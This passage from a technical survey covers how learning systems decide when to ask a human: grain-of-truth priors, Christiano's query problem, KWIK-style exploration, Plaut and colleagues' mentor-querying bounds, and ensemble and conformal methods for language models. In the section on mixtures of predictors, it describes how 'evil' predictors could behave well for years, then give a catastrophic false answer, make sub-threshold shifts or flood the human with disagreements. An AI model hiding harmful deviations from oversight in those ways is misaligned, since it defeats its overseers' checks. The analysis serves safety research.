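Their alternative was for the system to represent ambiguity with a joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions, rather than with a set of competing hypotheses. This distribution would have to contain a "grain of truth".

MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a talk that Taylor gave in 2016, states the assumption precisely. Q is the system's prior, which gives each possible rule f a probability before the system has seen any answers. P is an unknown "true" prior. The system has only Q, but it should do almost as well, on average over P, as if it knew P. That would be hopeless if the two had nothing in common, so the talk assumes that for some number k,

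**Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every f.**

If k is 1,000 and P gives a rule a probability of 20%, Q must give it at least 0.02%. Q can then be written as a mixture in which P has a weight of at least 1/1,000. If P puts all its probability on one rule, the assumption is ordinary realizability, with a prior probability of at least 1/k for the true rule.

The inequality limits how badly Q can predict. Summing it over all the rules that fit a series of answers shows that Q gives the series at least 1/k of the probability that P gives it. Log loss, a standard measure of such predictions, is log₂(1/p) bits when the predictor gave the correct answer probability p. With k = 1,000, Q's total log loss is therefore at most 10 bits higher than P's, however many answers there are.

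This limit applies only to questions whose answers the system sees, and it doesn't determine which questions the system should ask. The talk mentions initial results suggesting that a system can do well and avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some cases, including online supervised learning, but this work was unfinished. Taylor and colleagues also noted that exact reasoning with a full joint distribution would be intractable, so a practical system would need good approximations.

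### 100,000 questions a day and one human answer

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, posed a problem in 2016 about how to choose questions for a powerful predictor. The setting is as follows:

- Every day, a system answers N = 100,000 questions by predicting what a human would say. The human has time to answer one of them.
- A day is good if all 100,000 predictions are acceptable, and bad otherwise.
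- The questions come from the same distribution every day.
- There is a reference predictor whose predictions are acceptable. Any predictor whose expected log loss for the day is less than one bit above the reference's is acceptable too.
- On any series of answers, the system's predictor has a total log loss at most R = 10 bits above the reference's.

The aim is to have as few bad days as possible, where a bad day is one on which the predictor's expected loss over all the questions is at least one bit above the reference's. If the system asks the human one random question each day, the excess on that question is, on average, only 1/100,000 of the excess over all the questions. The excess on the questions that the human answers can total at most 10 bits, so the bound is N · R = 1,000,000 bad days, or more than 2,700 years.

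The system can do far better if it has an explicit list of hypotheses. If hypotheses as good as the reference make up at least 1/1,000 of the total weight, asking the most disputed question each day leads to at most 1,000 bad days, which is less than three years. This limit no longer depends on the number of questions per day. In the simplest case, there are 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, all giving definite answers, and one hypothesis is right. A day can be bad only if some remaining hypothesis disagrees with the right one on one of that day's questions. The answer to the most disputed question then removes at least one hypothesis, so there can be at most 999 bad days.

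Christiano thought that no strategy could guarantee fewer than about min(2^R, N) bad days, which is 1,024 for these numbers. In his worst case, there are many equally likely hypotheses, say 1,024, and each predicts an unusual answer to one question, which is different for each hypothesis. The true hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/1,024, which corresponds to 10 bits. The predictor predicts the usual answer to every question, so it is wrong about one, but it cannot tell in advance which. Each human answer tests only one hypothesis, and the system may have to test nearly all of them. A KWIK learner has the same difficulty when the answer is "yes" for exactly one of many possible inputs.

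Christiano was especially interested in a harder version, in which answering one question may involve asking the system many smaller ones. For example, someone who wants to know how many 100-bit prime numbers there are could ask how many start with each possible sequence of bits. An error in any of the smaller answers can make the final answer wrong. Asking about every sequence of up to 100 bits makes N more than 10³⁰, so only a bound that doesn't depend on N would be useful.

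### Why an opaque predictor hides its disagreements

The bound of 1,000 holds only if the system can compare the hypotheses' predictions. An opaque predictor gives only one probability for each answer, and very different situations can produce the same probability.

Suppose the system gives "approve" a probability of 50%. It may be combining two equally likely hypotheses, one that gives approval a probability of 100% and one that gives it 0%. The person's answer would then eliminate one of them. But the system may instead have correctly learned that the person approves such requests half the time, and then the answer would teach it nothing. A system that asked about every prediction near 50% could spend all the human's time on questions of this second kind, which are also what makes learning from noisy answers so slow.

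A confident prediction is no easier to interpret. If the predictor gives "decline" a probability of 0.1%, that may be how often the person declines by mistake. It may also be the weight of a single hypothesis, out of 1,024, that predicts "decline" with certainty. If that hypothesis is the true one, asking this one question could identify it.

The useful measure is the gap between the predictor's loss and the reference's, but the system has no access to the reference's predictions. Christiano also considered having the predictor search for questions it would answer badly. This has the same problem, because a bad score may only mean that the person's answer was unpredictable.

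The system would get more information from a prediction of how likely the person would be to approve a request if they had already approved an identical one. In the example with two certain hypotheses, the probability rises from 50% to 100%, while for a coin flip it stays at 50%. Christiano's setting allows such conditional predictions. But he also wanted a method that works when the predictor's errors are adversarial, and those errors could affect the conditional predictions too.

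### A mixture of good and bad predictors

Taylor proposed a partial solution in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*. It applies to a simpler problem, in which the system can consult n predictors. One is good and the others may be "arbitrarily evil", but the system isn't told which is which.

Asking the most disputed question is risky here, because a bad predictor can influence the choice. It could deliberately disagree about a strange question that does harm when the system puts it to a person. In Taylor's scheme, the system therefore asks only about questions that come up naturally:

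1. A question arrives, and the system collects the predictions of all predictors that have scored well so far.
2. If these predictions differ significantly, it asks the human, outputs the human's answer and scores every predictor on it.
3. If they don't, it outputs the shared prediction.

This is close to KWIK's enumeration algorithm, and it works well in simple cases. Suppose there are 100 predictors that give definite answers, and the good one is always right. As in enumeration, the human answers at most 99 questions, and the system never outputs a wrong answer. A bad predictor might answer correctly for years and then give a false answer to a question where an error would be disastrous, but the good predictor would disagree, so the human would decide.

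Taylor hoped to prove that the number of queries grows not much faster than n, even when the predictions are probabilities. The noisy union rule of Li and colleagues already has such a bound, of order (n/ε²) · ln(n/δ), for yes-or-no questions and a good predictor whose probabilities are accurate. Ignoring constants, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, that is about 76,000 queries for 100 predictors and about 166,000 for 200.

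The scheme has other weaknesses. A bad predictor can shift the output slightly on every question, as long as each shift stays below the threshold for a significant difference. Bad predictors can also time their disagreements. If all 99 disagree on different questions on the same day, a person who can answer only one question a day will leave 98 waiting. Taylor suggests searching in advance for disputed questions among those likely to come up. The search should be weak and shouldn't examine the predictors' internal workings, because a powerful search could again find questions that a bad predictor had designed.

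The scheme doesn't solve Christiano's original problem, because it needs access to each predictor separately. An opaque predictor provides only the combined output of the predictors inside it.

### Imitation with leftover probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a learner that must imitate a mentor, a human or other supervisor who shows the right action when asked. Neither the mentor nor the environment ever resets, so one mistake can change everything that follows. The paper's Bayesian imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action, so the probabilities add up to less than 100%. It queries the mentor with the remaining probability.

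One way to underestimate is to give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the mentor gives it:

| | Approve | Decline | Query the mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | – |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | – |
| Imitator | 60% | 10% | 30% |

If model A is right, the imitator declines 10% of the time itself, and the mentor declines in another 3% of cases after a query. The total is 13%, compared with 10% for the mentor alone. If model B is right, together they approve the request 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the mentor alone. In either case, no action becomes more than 1.3 times as likely as it would be under the mentor, so an action the mentor would never take has zero probability. If the models agree, no probability is left over and the imitator doesn't query.

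Over many rounds, these factors multiply, so the imitator can stay close to the mentor's behaviour only if the leftover probability shrinks quickly. Cohen and colleagues report that their imitator's queries quickly become rare. Their main result is an upper limit on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the mentor had acted the whole time. The limit applies even to disasters nobody has described in advance, provided the mentor would probably have avoided them.

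The rule in the table still depends on one of the plausible models being right. If the mentor would never approve a request but both models assign approval a probability of at least 60%, the imitator will approve it at least 60% of the time without asking.

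## Asking during a sequence of actions, and when a mistake cannot be undone

A program that acts in the world partly determines which questions it will face next. One wrong action can lead it into situations it would otherwise have avoided, and sometimes it cannot return. Li and colleagues designed the KWIK framework with such programs in mind, but in reinforcement learning there is usually no human to respond when the program outputs ⊥ ("I don't know"). Instead, the program tries the action and observes the result.

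### Optimism about the unknown

Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the program is in some state and chooses an action. It then receives a reward and moves to another state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. At the start, the program knows neither the rewards nor the probabilities.

R-max, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, assumes that anything unknown is as good as it could possibly be. KWIK-Rmax applies this principle with any KWIK learner:

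1. For each state and action, the KWIK learner predicts the reward and the probabilities of the next states, or outputs ⊥.
2. Wherever the learner outputs ⊥, the program assumes that the action leads to an imaginary state that pays the highest possible reward forever.
3. The program calculates the best plan for this partly imaginary environment and takes the plan's next action.
4. If the learner had output ⊥ for that action, it now receives the observed reward and next state.

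Because of this optimism, a limit on the number of ⊥s also limits poor behaviour. Suppose a building has 100 rooms with four possible actions in each, and taking a given action in a given room always has the same result. The program makes many trips of equal length from the same starting room. A learner that memorizes results outputs ⊥ for at most 400 combinations of room and action.

If the program meets no ⊥ on a trip, it earns exactly what its plan predicted. It can only have overestimated the unknown actions, so no other plan could have earned more. If it meets a ⊥, the learner finds out the result, and one fewer combination is unknown. So at most 400 trips can earn less than the best possible trip.

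When results are random, the predictions are only approximately right and a plan may reach an unknown action only occasionally, so the limit on poor steps is higher, though still polynomial in the problem's parameters. As Szita and Szepesvári summarise it, a program that plans with a learned model is efficient if its model learner is efficient in the KWIK sense.

A better KWIK learner therefore reduces trial and error. Walsh and Littman used their linear regression algorithm to learn the reward function of a factored MDP, in which several variables together describe the state. Twenty yes-or-no variables give 1,048,576 states, and a learner that memorizes the reward for each state may output ⊥ once per state. If the reward is a noiseless weighted sum of the variables, a linear learner outputs ⊥ at most 20 times.

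### When exploring does lasting harm

KWIK-Rmax steers the learner towards actions whose outcomes it can't yet predict. This is reasonable for a robot in a building where it can always return to the start, but not where an unfamiliar action might destroy the robot.

In their 2025 paper on irreversible errors, Plaut and colleagues illustrate the problem with an environment they call "Heaven or Hell". The program chooses between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. KWIK-Rmax treats both as excellent and picks one, so it may well get low reward forever. A more cautious rule would do no better, because the program can't learn anything about either action without trying it.

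The usual guarantee for KWIK-Rmax still holds in this environment. Under that guarantee, a step counts as poor only if the program could have done clearly better from its current state. All actions in Hell are equally bad, so the irreversible choice counts as one poor step and every later step counts as optimal. Plaut and colleagues point out that several other standard measures have the same problem.

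Researchers have dealt with mistakes that cannot be undone in three ways. Most assume that every error is recoverable, for example because someone periodically resets the program. Others give the program safety knowledge in advance, such as a complete list of dangerous actions or one policy known to be safe. A third approach lets the program ask for help.

### Demonstrations from a teacher

In apprenticeship learning, a teacher shows the program how to do a task. Walsh, Littman and two co-authors connected this setting to KWIK in 2010. In their protocol, the program acts on its own, and the teacher gives a demonstration if they can do better. The aim is to limit the number of demonstrations. The program's model doesn't have to meet all of KWIK's requirements for this, because a limited number of wrong predictions is acceptable.

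This makes some problems far easier. Suppose a robot's action works only if certain conditions hold, such as "the gripper is empty", and the robot doesn't know which of 20 possible conditions matter. The problem has the same structure as the form with 20 boxes, for which an environment can force a KWIK learner to output ⊥ 184,756 times. Under KWIK-Rmax, each ⊥ would be a reason to try the action in another situation.

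With a teacher, the robot can start by assuming that all 20 conditions are necessary and attempt the action only when they all hold. If this caution makes it miss a better plan, the teacher demonstrates that plan, which includes the action in a situation where the robot expected it to fail. Each such demonstration rules out at least one condition, so 20 are enough if the robot already understands the rest of its environment. The robot's wrong predictions do no harm because they are about actions the teacher carries out.

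The limit covers only demonstrations, however. The teacher decides when to step in, and so has to watch the robot or check its results.

### Asking an expert about selected steps

A program can also imitate an expert without modelling the environment. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, it learns from recordings of the expert at work. But its own small errors can lead it into states that the recordings don't cover. DAgger, a widely used algorithm from 2011, avoids this by letting the program act and asking the expert what they would have done in the states it reached. This often takes many queries.

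Sekhari and colleagues reduce the number of queries with RAVIOLI, which extends their selective sampling algorithm SAGE to sequences of actions. The learner runs for T episodes of H steps each and uses a separate regression routine for each of the H steps. At every step, it takes the action it currently estimates to be best and moves to the next state. After moving, it applies SAGE's query rule to the state it just left. If its margin there is too small compared with the confidence width, it asks the expert which action was right.

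Because the answer comes after the action, it can improve later episodes but can't prevent the mistake in question.

Regret is the difference between the reward that the expert's preferred actions would have earned and the reward the learner earns. Let T_{ε,h} be the number of episodes in which the expert's preferred actions lead, at step h, to a state where the expert's margin is at most ε. Reg_h is the error bound of the regression routine for step h. For the best value of ε, and apart from logarithmic factors, Sekhari and colleagues prove that

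- regret is of order **H · Σ T_{ε,h} + (H/ε²) · Σ Reg_h**;
- the number of queries is of order **H · Σ T_{ε,h} + (H/ε²) · Σ Reg_h · (eluder dimension for step h)**.

The sums run over the H steps. The factor H appears because one wrong action can change the rest of the episode. In ordinary selective sampling, when two answers are almost equally likely to be right, choosing either one adds at most ε to the regret. Here a close decision can add up to H, because the two actions may lead to very different states.

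Suppose a learner goes through 100,000 episodes of 20 steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The expert's margin is always above 0.5, and each routine chooses among 1,000 functions with an eluder dimension of 10. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret bound is about 11,000, or 0.6% of the maximum total reward, and the query bound is about 111,000, or 5.5% of all steps.

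The expert needs a clear preference only in states that their own preferred actions would lead to. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of human drivers, who know what to do in normal situations but may be unsure in a rare emergency. A bound for DAgger would require the expert to be confident in every state the learner might reach.

They also show that learning from recordings alone can be impractical when the expert sometimes chooses the wrong action. In some environments, any method that can't ask questions needs on the order of 2^H demonstrations for a task of H steps, or about a million for 20 steps. As a rough illustration, an expert who chooses the right action 62.5% of the time, a margin of 0.25, gets all 20 steps right in only about one demonstration in 12,000. Recordings therefore rarely show the later states of a perfect run. When the expert never errs, there is no comparable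 gap between learning from recordings and learning by asking.

Another version of the algorithm learns from several experts, such as one driver who knows motorways and another who knows city traffic. The learner combines their answers by a fixed rule, for example following the majority of those who are confident. It can then behave better than any single expert, but each query has to go to every expert.

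Sekhari and colleagues tested their method on Cartpole, a simulated task in which a moving cart must balance a pole. The method performed as well as methods that query all the time, while making significantly fewer queries. A failure in this simulation does little harm because the next episode starts afresh, and the theory relies on the same kind of reset.

### When one catastrophe ends everything

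Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied a learner that cannot recover from a catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a crashed vehicle. In their model, an action's payoff is the probability that it causes no catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is therefore the product of all the payoffs.

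Small risks add up under this rule. If every action has a 0.01% risk, the learner gets through 10,000 rounds with probability 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. The same learner would be excellent by the usual standard of online learning, because its average loss per round is only 0.0001.

The learner can ask a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI surgeon or a driver who can take over the wheel. The mentor shows the action they would take, and the learner takes it, so a round in which the learner asks is as safe as if the mentor were acting. In RAVIOLI, by contrast, the answer comes too late. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the learner's. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 99% and the learner does so with probability 96%, the regret is 0.03.

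Plaut and colleagues want both this total regret and the share of rounds with a query to go to zero as the number of rounds T grows. A longer run can involve less total risk because the learner knows T in advance and can be more careful from the beginning.

The learner never observes the payoffs, so all its information comes from the mentor's answers. This reflects reality, where one sees only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was. Low regret also means only that the learner does nearly as well as the mentor, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

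### Learning from similar situations

To act without a query, the learner has to transfer what it knows from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume that this works between similar inputs, which they call local generalization. Each input x is a list of n features, and π(x) is the mentor's action for it. For some number L and all inputs x and x′,

**|payoff of π(x) at x − payoff of π(x′) at x| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).**

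If L is 0.5 and two patients are 0.02 apart, giving one the treatment the mentor chose for the other adds at most one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe.

Whether the assumption holds depends on the features. Plaut and colleagues later gave the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot normally have similar cancer risks. If the risk rose sharply at 3 mm, describing spots by size alone would violate the assumption, and suitable features would have to place the two spots far apart. The learner doesn't need to know these features or L, but it needs a way to measure how far an input is from earlier ones.

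Without such an assumption, every departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, so the learner would have to avoid all errors, as KWIK requires. Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible in general with few queries, even if the inputs are spread out randomly and the mentor's rule comes from a class of finite VC dimension. Some simple classes are exceptions. For example, CAL learns a cut from a random stream with few queries and no errors.

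### Why help and similarity are not enough

Local generalization alone doesn't solve the problem either. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which an algorithm queries the mentor goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1. This means there are environments in which the mentor would never cause a catastrophe but the learner almost certainly will. This is true even if the inputs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner knows all of them in advance.

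The proof constructs an environment in which the mentor's answers are informative only very close to where the learner asked. With a million rounds, at most 1,000 queries and L = 1, it works as follows:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into 2,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe.
2. The other action is slightly risky. Its risk is zero at the edges of the section and rises to 0.025% in the middle, which is as steep as local generalization permits.
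3. Both actions are safe at the edges, so the coin toss in one section has no effect on the next. An answer therefore reveals nothing about other sections.
4. The learner can ask about at most 1,000 sections. In the other 1,000 or more, it has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time. That amounts to roughly 250,000 mistakes.
5. The average risk per mistake is 0.0125%. Over 250,000 mistakes, the probability of avoiding catastrophe falls to about e^(−31), which is less than one in a trillion.

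The number of sections must be well above the number of queries but well below the number of rounds. With a million sections, each mistake would do so little harm that a learner that was wrong every time would still have about a 78% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The mentor's rule in this construction can be any pattern of safe actions across the sections, so the class of possible rules becomes more flexible as the run gets longer. The learner can succeed only if something restricts this class.

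### Random queries plus a check for unfamiliar inputs

For their positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner knows a class containing the mentor's rule, and that one of two conditions holds:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. The inputs may then be fully adversarial.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs are smooth. An adversary may choose the distribution of each input, but no region may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution.

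Cuts at any point between 0 and 1 satisfy only the VC condition, because their Littlestone dimension is infinite.

The algorithm combines Hedge, the weighting method behind the label-efficient forecaster, with a check for unfamiliar inputs. For two possible actions, it works as follows:

1. The learner replaces the class with a finite list of rules that approximates it, and gives every rule a weight of 1.
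2. In each round, it queries the mentor with probability p = 1/√(εT) and reduces the weights of the rules that were wrong. It updates the weights only on these random queries.
3. Otherwise, it picks a rule at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and notes the action that this rule proposes.
4. It searches its stored answers for an input within a distance of ε^(1/n) for which the mentor took that same action.
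5. If it finds one, it takes the proposed action. If not, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the answer.

A nearby input counts in step 4 only if the mentor took the proposed action there. For example, if the learner is about to approve a request, a very similar request that the mentor declined is not evidence that approval is safe.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes to the order of εT, apart from logarithmic factors. The check for unfamiliar inputs limits the cost of each mistake to L · ε^(1/n). Regret is therefore of order T · ε^(1 + 1/n). A smaller ε makes the learner safer but increases the number of queries. With ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)), Plaut and colleagues obtain

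- regret of order **T^(−1/(2n+1))**;
- a number of queries of order **T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))**.

Because the learner's behaviour doesn't depend on the payoffs, the bounds hold simultaneously for all payoffs that satisfy local generalization. With more than two actions, the learner runs a separate copy of the algorithm to evaluate each action, and the number of queries can grow in proportion to the number of actions.

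### What this means for the mentor's time

For a million rounds and one feature, ε is 0.0001. The learner queries at random in 10% of rounds, or 100,000 times. For ten features, the query probability rises to 72%, or about 720,000 queries. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the mentor works about 830 hours in the first case and 6,000 in the second. The mentor also has to be available throughout the run, because the learner can't act until the answer arrives.

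The share of rounds in which the learner queries the human falls slowly as runs get longer. With one feature, it falls from 10% after a million rounds to about 3% after a billion. With ten features, it is still 61% after a billion rounds and would take about 10⁴² rounds to reach 10%.

The safety guarantee also weakens as the number of features grows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on regret over a million rounds is about 0.01 with one feature and 0.52 with ten. In the second case, the mentor would answer most of the questions, but the learner could still be 52 percentage points more likely than the mentor to cause a catastrophe.

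Even the figure for one feature is optimistic, because it leaves out a logarithmic factor. If scores can be any number between 0 and 1, and the mentor uses one of 1,024 evenly spaced cuts, the proof allows up to 1,386 mistakes. For L = 1, each mistake adds at most 0.01 percentage points of risk, so the total added risk is at most about 14 percentage points, with about 111,000 queries.

The earlier methods are much better for a class this simple. If the learner asks only when the remaining cuts disagree, it always takes the mentor's action and so has no regret. It needs about 14 queries on average if the scores are random, and at most 1,023 if they arrive in the worst order. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues is useful for larger classes. For example, if the cut can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, no finite KWIK bound exists, but their result still applies to smooth inputs.

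The length of the list of rules can be a practical obstacle, because the learner has to consider every rule in every round. With ε = 0.0001, the list may need up to 410,000 rules for a class of VC dimension 1 and about 10²⁸ for a class of VC dimension 5.

### Actions that change what comes next

The 2024 model compares the learner and the mentor on the same inputs. If the learner drives onto a frozen lake, the model from then on compares its driving with how the mentor would drive on ice, even if the mentor would never have gone there. The model also scores the learner only on avoiding catastrophe, so a learner that never does anything useful can score perfectly if its mentor is equally passive.

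Plaut and colleagues removed both limitations in 2025. The learner now acts without resets in an MDP that may contain irreversible actions and infinitely many states. Regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state minus the learner's total reward. In "Heaven or Hell", a learner that picks Hell when the mentor would have picked Heaven loses almost the maximum possible reward.

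The proof builds the algorithm for this setting from an ordinary online learner in three steps, called reductions.

Any algorithm that learns from the correct answer in every round can be adapted to learn from occasional queries. Suppose it queries at random, k times on average in T rounds, and learns only from those rounds. Because the queried rounds are a random sample, its regret is at most T/k times what it would be over k rounds with full feedback. For example, the halving algorithm makes at most ten mistakes on 1,024 cuts with full feedback. With 10,000 random queries in a million rounds, it makes at most 10 × 100 = 1,000 mistakes on average.

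A learner can turn an online learning algorithm that makes few mistakes into one that causes few catastrophes. It takes the action the algorithm proposes if the mentor took the same action in a nearby state, and otherwise asks the mentor. The 2024 paper used this check only with Hedge, but it now works with any suitable online learning algorithm.

**From few catastrophes to high reward.** This reduction keeps the same algorithm and applies local generalization to the probabilities of the next states. If the learner wrongly copies an action from a nearby state, those probabilities change only slightly. The learner also makes few mistakes, so at any time its probability of being in each state is close to the mentor's. Any remaining difference can affect the reward in all T steps, so the bound on lost reward is roughly T times the bound on catastrophe risk. The average loss per step is therefore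 at most roughly the risk bound, which goes to zero as T grows.

The number of queries and the lost reward are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from logarithmic factors. The table compares the bounds on queries and on total added catastrophe risk for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Version | Features | Queries | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 100,000 | 1% |
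| 2025 | 1 | 31,600 | 3.2% |
| 2024 | 10 | 720,000 | 52% |
| 2025 | 10 | 534,000 | 53% |

The newer version saves much of the mentor's time but allows more risk. In the example with 1,024 evenly spaced cuts, the bound on queries falls from about 111,000 to 33,000, and the limit on added risk rises from 14 to 32 percentage points.

### Earlier work with finitely many states

Two papers from 2019, one by Kosoy on what she calls delegative reinforcement learning and one by Maillard and colleagues, had already used outside help to limit lost reward in environments with irreversible actions. As Plaut and colleagues describe them, both assume a finite number of states, and their regret bounds grow in proportion to that number. This works for small environments, where the learner could eventually ask about every state, but an environment described by just ten features with ten possible values each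 already has ten billion states.

Maillard and colleagues let the learner ask for trial runs from its current state. Their bound includes a number that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. Plaut and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, both the regret and the number of trial runs grow in proportion to the number of time steps, so the learner never becomes independent.

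Kosoy's learner keeps a probability for each of a finite number of hypotheses about the environment, as Bayesian imitation does for models of the mentor. The method assumes that one of the hypotheses is right, but it lets the learner eventually do better than its mentor. The learner's reward approaches the best possible as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the learner comes close to the mentor's performance.

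Neither of these earlier approaches needs a measure of similarity, so both avoid the steep growth in queries as the number of features increases. That growth comes from the enormous number of examples needed to have one near every point in a space of many dimensions, not from irreversibility. Plaut and colleagues note that a 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko, for infinitely many states and recoverable errors, has exactly the same exponent in its regret bound.

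Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect that starting with a set of recorded mentor decisions could greatly reduce the number of queries, because the learner would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking. They would also like a learner to draw lessons from near misses, as a person does after severe but nonfatal food poisoning.

The safety guarantee also depends on a perfect measure of distance between states. If the learner mistakes a dangerous new situation for a familiar one, it will act without asking, and the limit on how much harm each mistake can do no longer holds. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which remains a major open problem.

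## Neural networks, language models and real human labellers

The exact query rules need a hypothesis class that a program can search. A neural network computes its answers from millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and many settings of them fit the same human answers. To find out whether two such settings disagree on a new input, a learner would have to retrain the network once for each possible answer, and a failed attempt wouldn't prove that no setting gives that answer and still fits the human ones. The exact confidence width can't be computed either, because its formula requires a linear function of fixed features, and a network's features change as it learns.

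Zhu has proved bounds on how many answers an active learner needs when it uses neural networks. The learner can need exponentially fewer if it is allowed to abstain. Practical systems use approximations that take less computation but aren't covered by these bounds.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble of networks that learn from the same answers but start from different random parameters can stand in for the version space. Where the answers determine the output, the networks should agree. Elsewhere, their outputs depend on the random start and often differ, so the learner queries the human when the networks disagree.

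Training 100 large networks would take a lot of computation, so *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 small networks that share one large one. The system, built at Google DeepMind, predicts which of two responses a person will prefer. A language model, a neural network that generates text, converts each response into a list of features, and each small network turns these features into a score. Part of each small network keeps its random starting values throughout training, which helps preserve the differences between the small networks. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

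An ensemble is still much smaller than a version space. Suppose 1% of the hypotheses that fit the data disagree with the others about an input. CAL would query, but an ensemble of 100 hypotheses drawn independently at random has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of that 1%.

Real ensemble members aren't independent draws either. The 100 small networks all use the same features, so none can respond to a difference the features leave out. If the features in the tank example recorded brightness but not the tank's shape, the whole ensemble would agree on the wrong concept. Agreement therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and there is no proven limit on the number of queries.

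### Widths from a network's last layer

A learner can also treat the features in a network's last layer as fixed and use the confidence width for linear functions. When a person compares two responses, the width depends on the difference between the responses' features. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) connects this method to experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing measurements to make estimates as precise as possible. The paper compares eight scoring rules on two datasets and three language models.

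Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, prove bounds for an algorithm of this kind, called APPO. They assume that the value of a response is a linear function of d known features, and that the best response to any prompt beats every worse one by at least Δ. APPO queries the human only if the width for a pair of responses exceeds a threshold, and the designer has to know Δ to set that threshold. Apart from logarithmic factors, APPO makes at most on the order of d²/Δ² queries and has regret at most on the order of d²/Δ, however long it runs.

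For a large network, this bound is too high to be useful. A language model with eight billion parameters commonly has d = 4,096 features, so with Δ = 0.1, d²/Δ² is about 1.7 billion. The guarantee also fails if further training changes the features, because the widths then describe an outdated version of the network. Two inputs with similar features also get a small width even if a person would treat them very differently.

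### The model's own probability

The rule that takes the least computation is to query when the model's predicted probability is close to 50%. It has none of the guarantees, because the probability alone doesn't distinguish a lack of data from disagreement among people.

The rule can still reduce the number of answers needed. *Large Classification-Risk-Optional Label Acquisition* (2026) tested several selection rules on satellite data, averaging over 50 runs. With answers for 10% of the examples, targeted selection reduced the error rate from 18.51% to 17.47%. At the largest budget, the error rate was 15.64% for both querying near the boundary and querying at random.

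Random queries can restore a weaker guarantee. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) chooses at random whether to ask a person to compare the outputs of two language models. A separate model sets the probability of asking, and the paper suggests adding some purely random queries in case that model is wrong. If every comparison has a known chance of selection above zero, the evaluator can weight the answers as in importance-weighted active learning. This gives an unbiased estimate of how often people prefer one model to the other, but no guarantee about any single prediction.

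### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any model, but it needs a calibration step first:

1. Collect 99 typical cases that the model hasn't trained on, and ask a person for the right answer to each.
2. For each case, record the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
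3. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest, and use the 90th as the threshold.

For each new case, the learner forms the set of answers whose probability is at least the threshold. If the set contains exactly one answer, the learner acts on it. Otherwise, it asks the human.

Suppose the threshold is 20%. If the model gives "approve" 70%, "decline" 25% and "forward to a colleague" 5%, the set contains the first two answers, so the learner asks. If the probabilities are 90%, 8% and 2%, the set contains only "approve", so the learner approves the request without asking.

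The 90% guarantee follows from symmetry. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the 99 calibration cases, the probability the model assigns to its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That probability can fall below the threshold only if it takes one of the last ten places.

Ren and colleagues used this method in KnowNo, a 2023 system for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. A language model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability. If someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, both may be in the set, in which case the robot asks which one the person means. If the set at each of ten steps had an independent 90% chance of containing the correct step, all ten sets would do so only 35% of the time. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks,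 using the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct step in each task.

This guarantee is much weaker than KWIK's because it is an average over cases and holds only if future cases resemble the calibration cases. With a 90% target, 10% of the sets may omit the right answer. If the robot acts alone in 80% of cases and all the omissions occur there, one in eight of its unsupervised actions is wrong.

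There is also no limit on the number of queries. A robot with a poor model produces large sets and keeps asking, and the human's answers don't improve the model unless someone retrains it. The answers aren't a random sample of the robot's work, because the robot asks only when it is unsure. Recalibration therefore requires a person to label random cases, including many that the robot would have handled alone.

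### Choosing comparisons for preference training

Developers of language models ask people which of two responses they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to write responses with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model.

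Labelling comparisons takes a lot of human time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used fewer than 20 annotators over about nine months. Each comparison took between 10 seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

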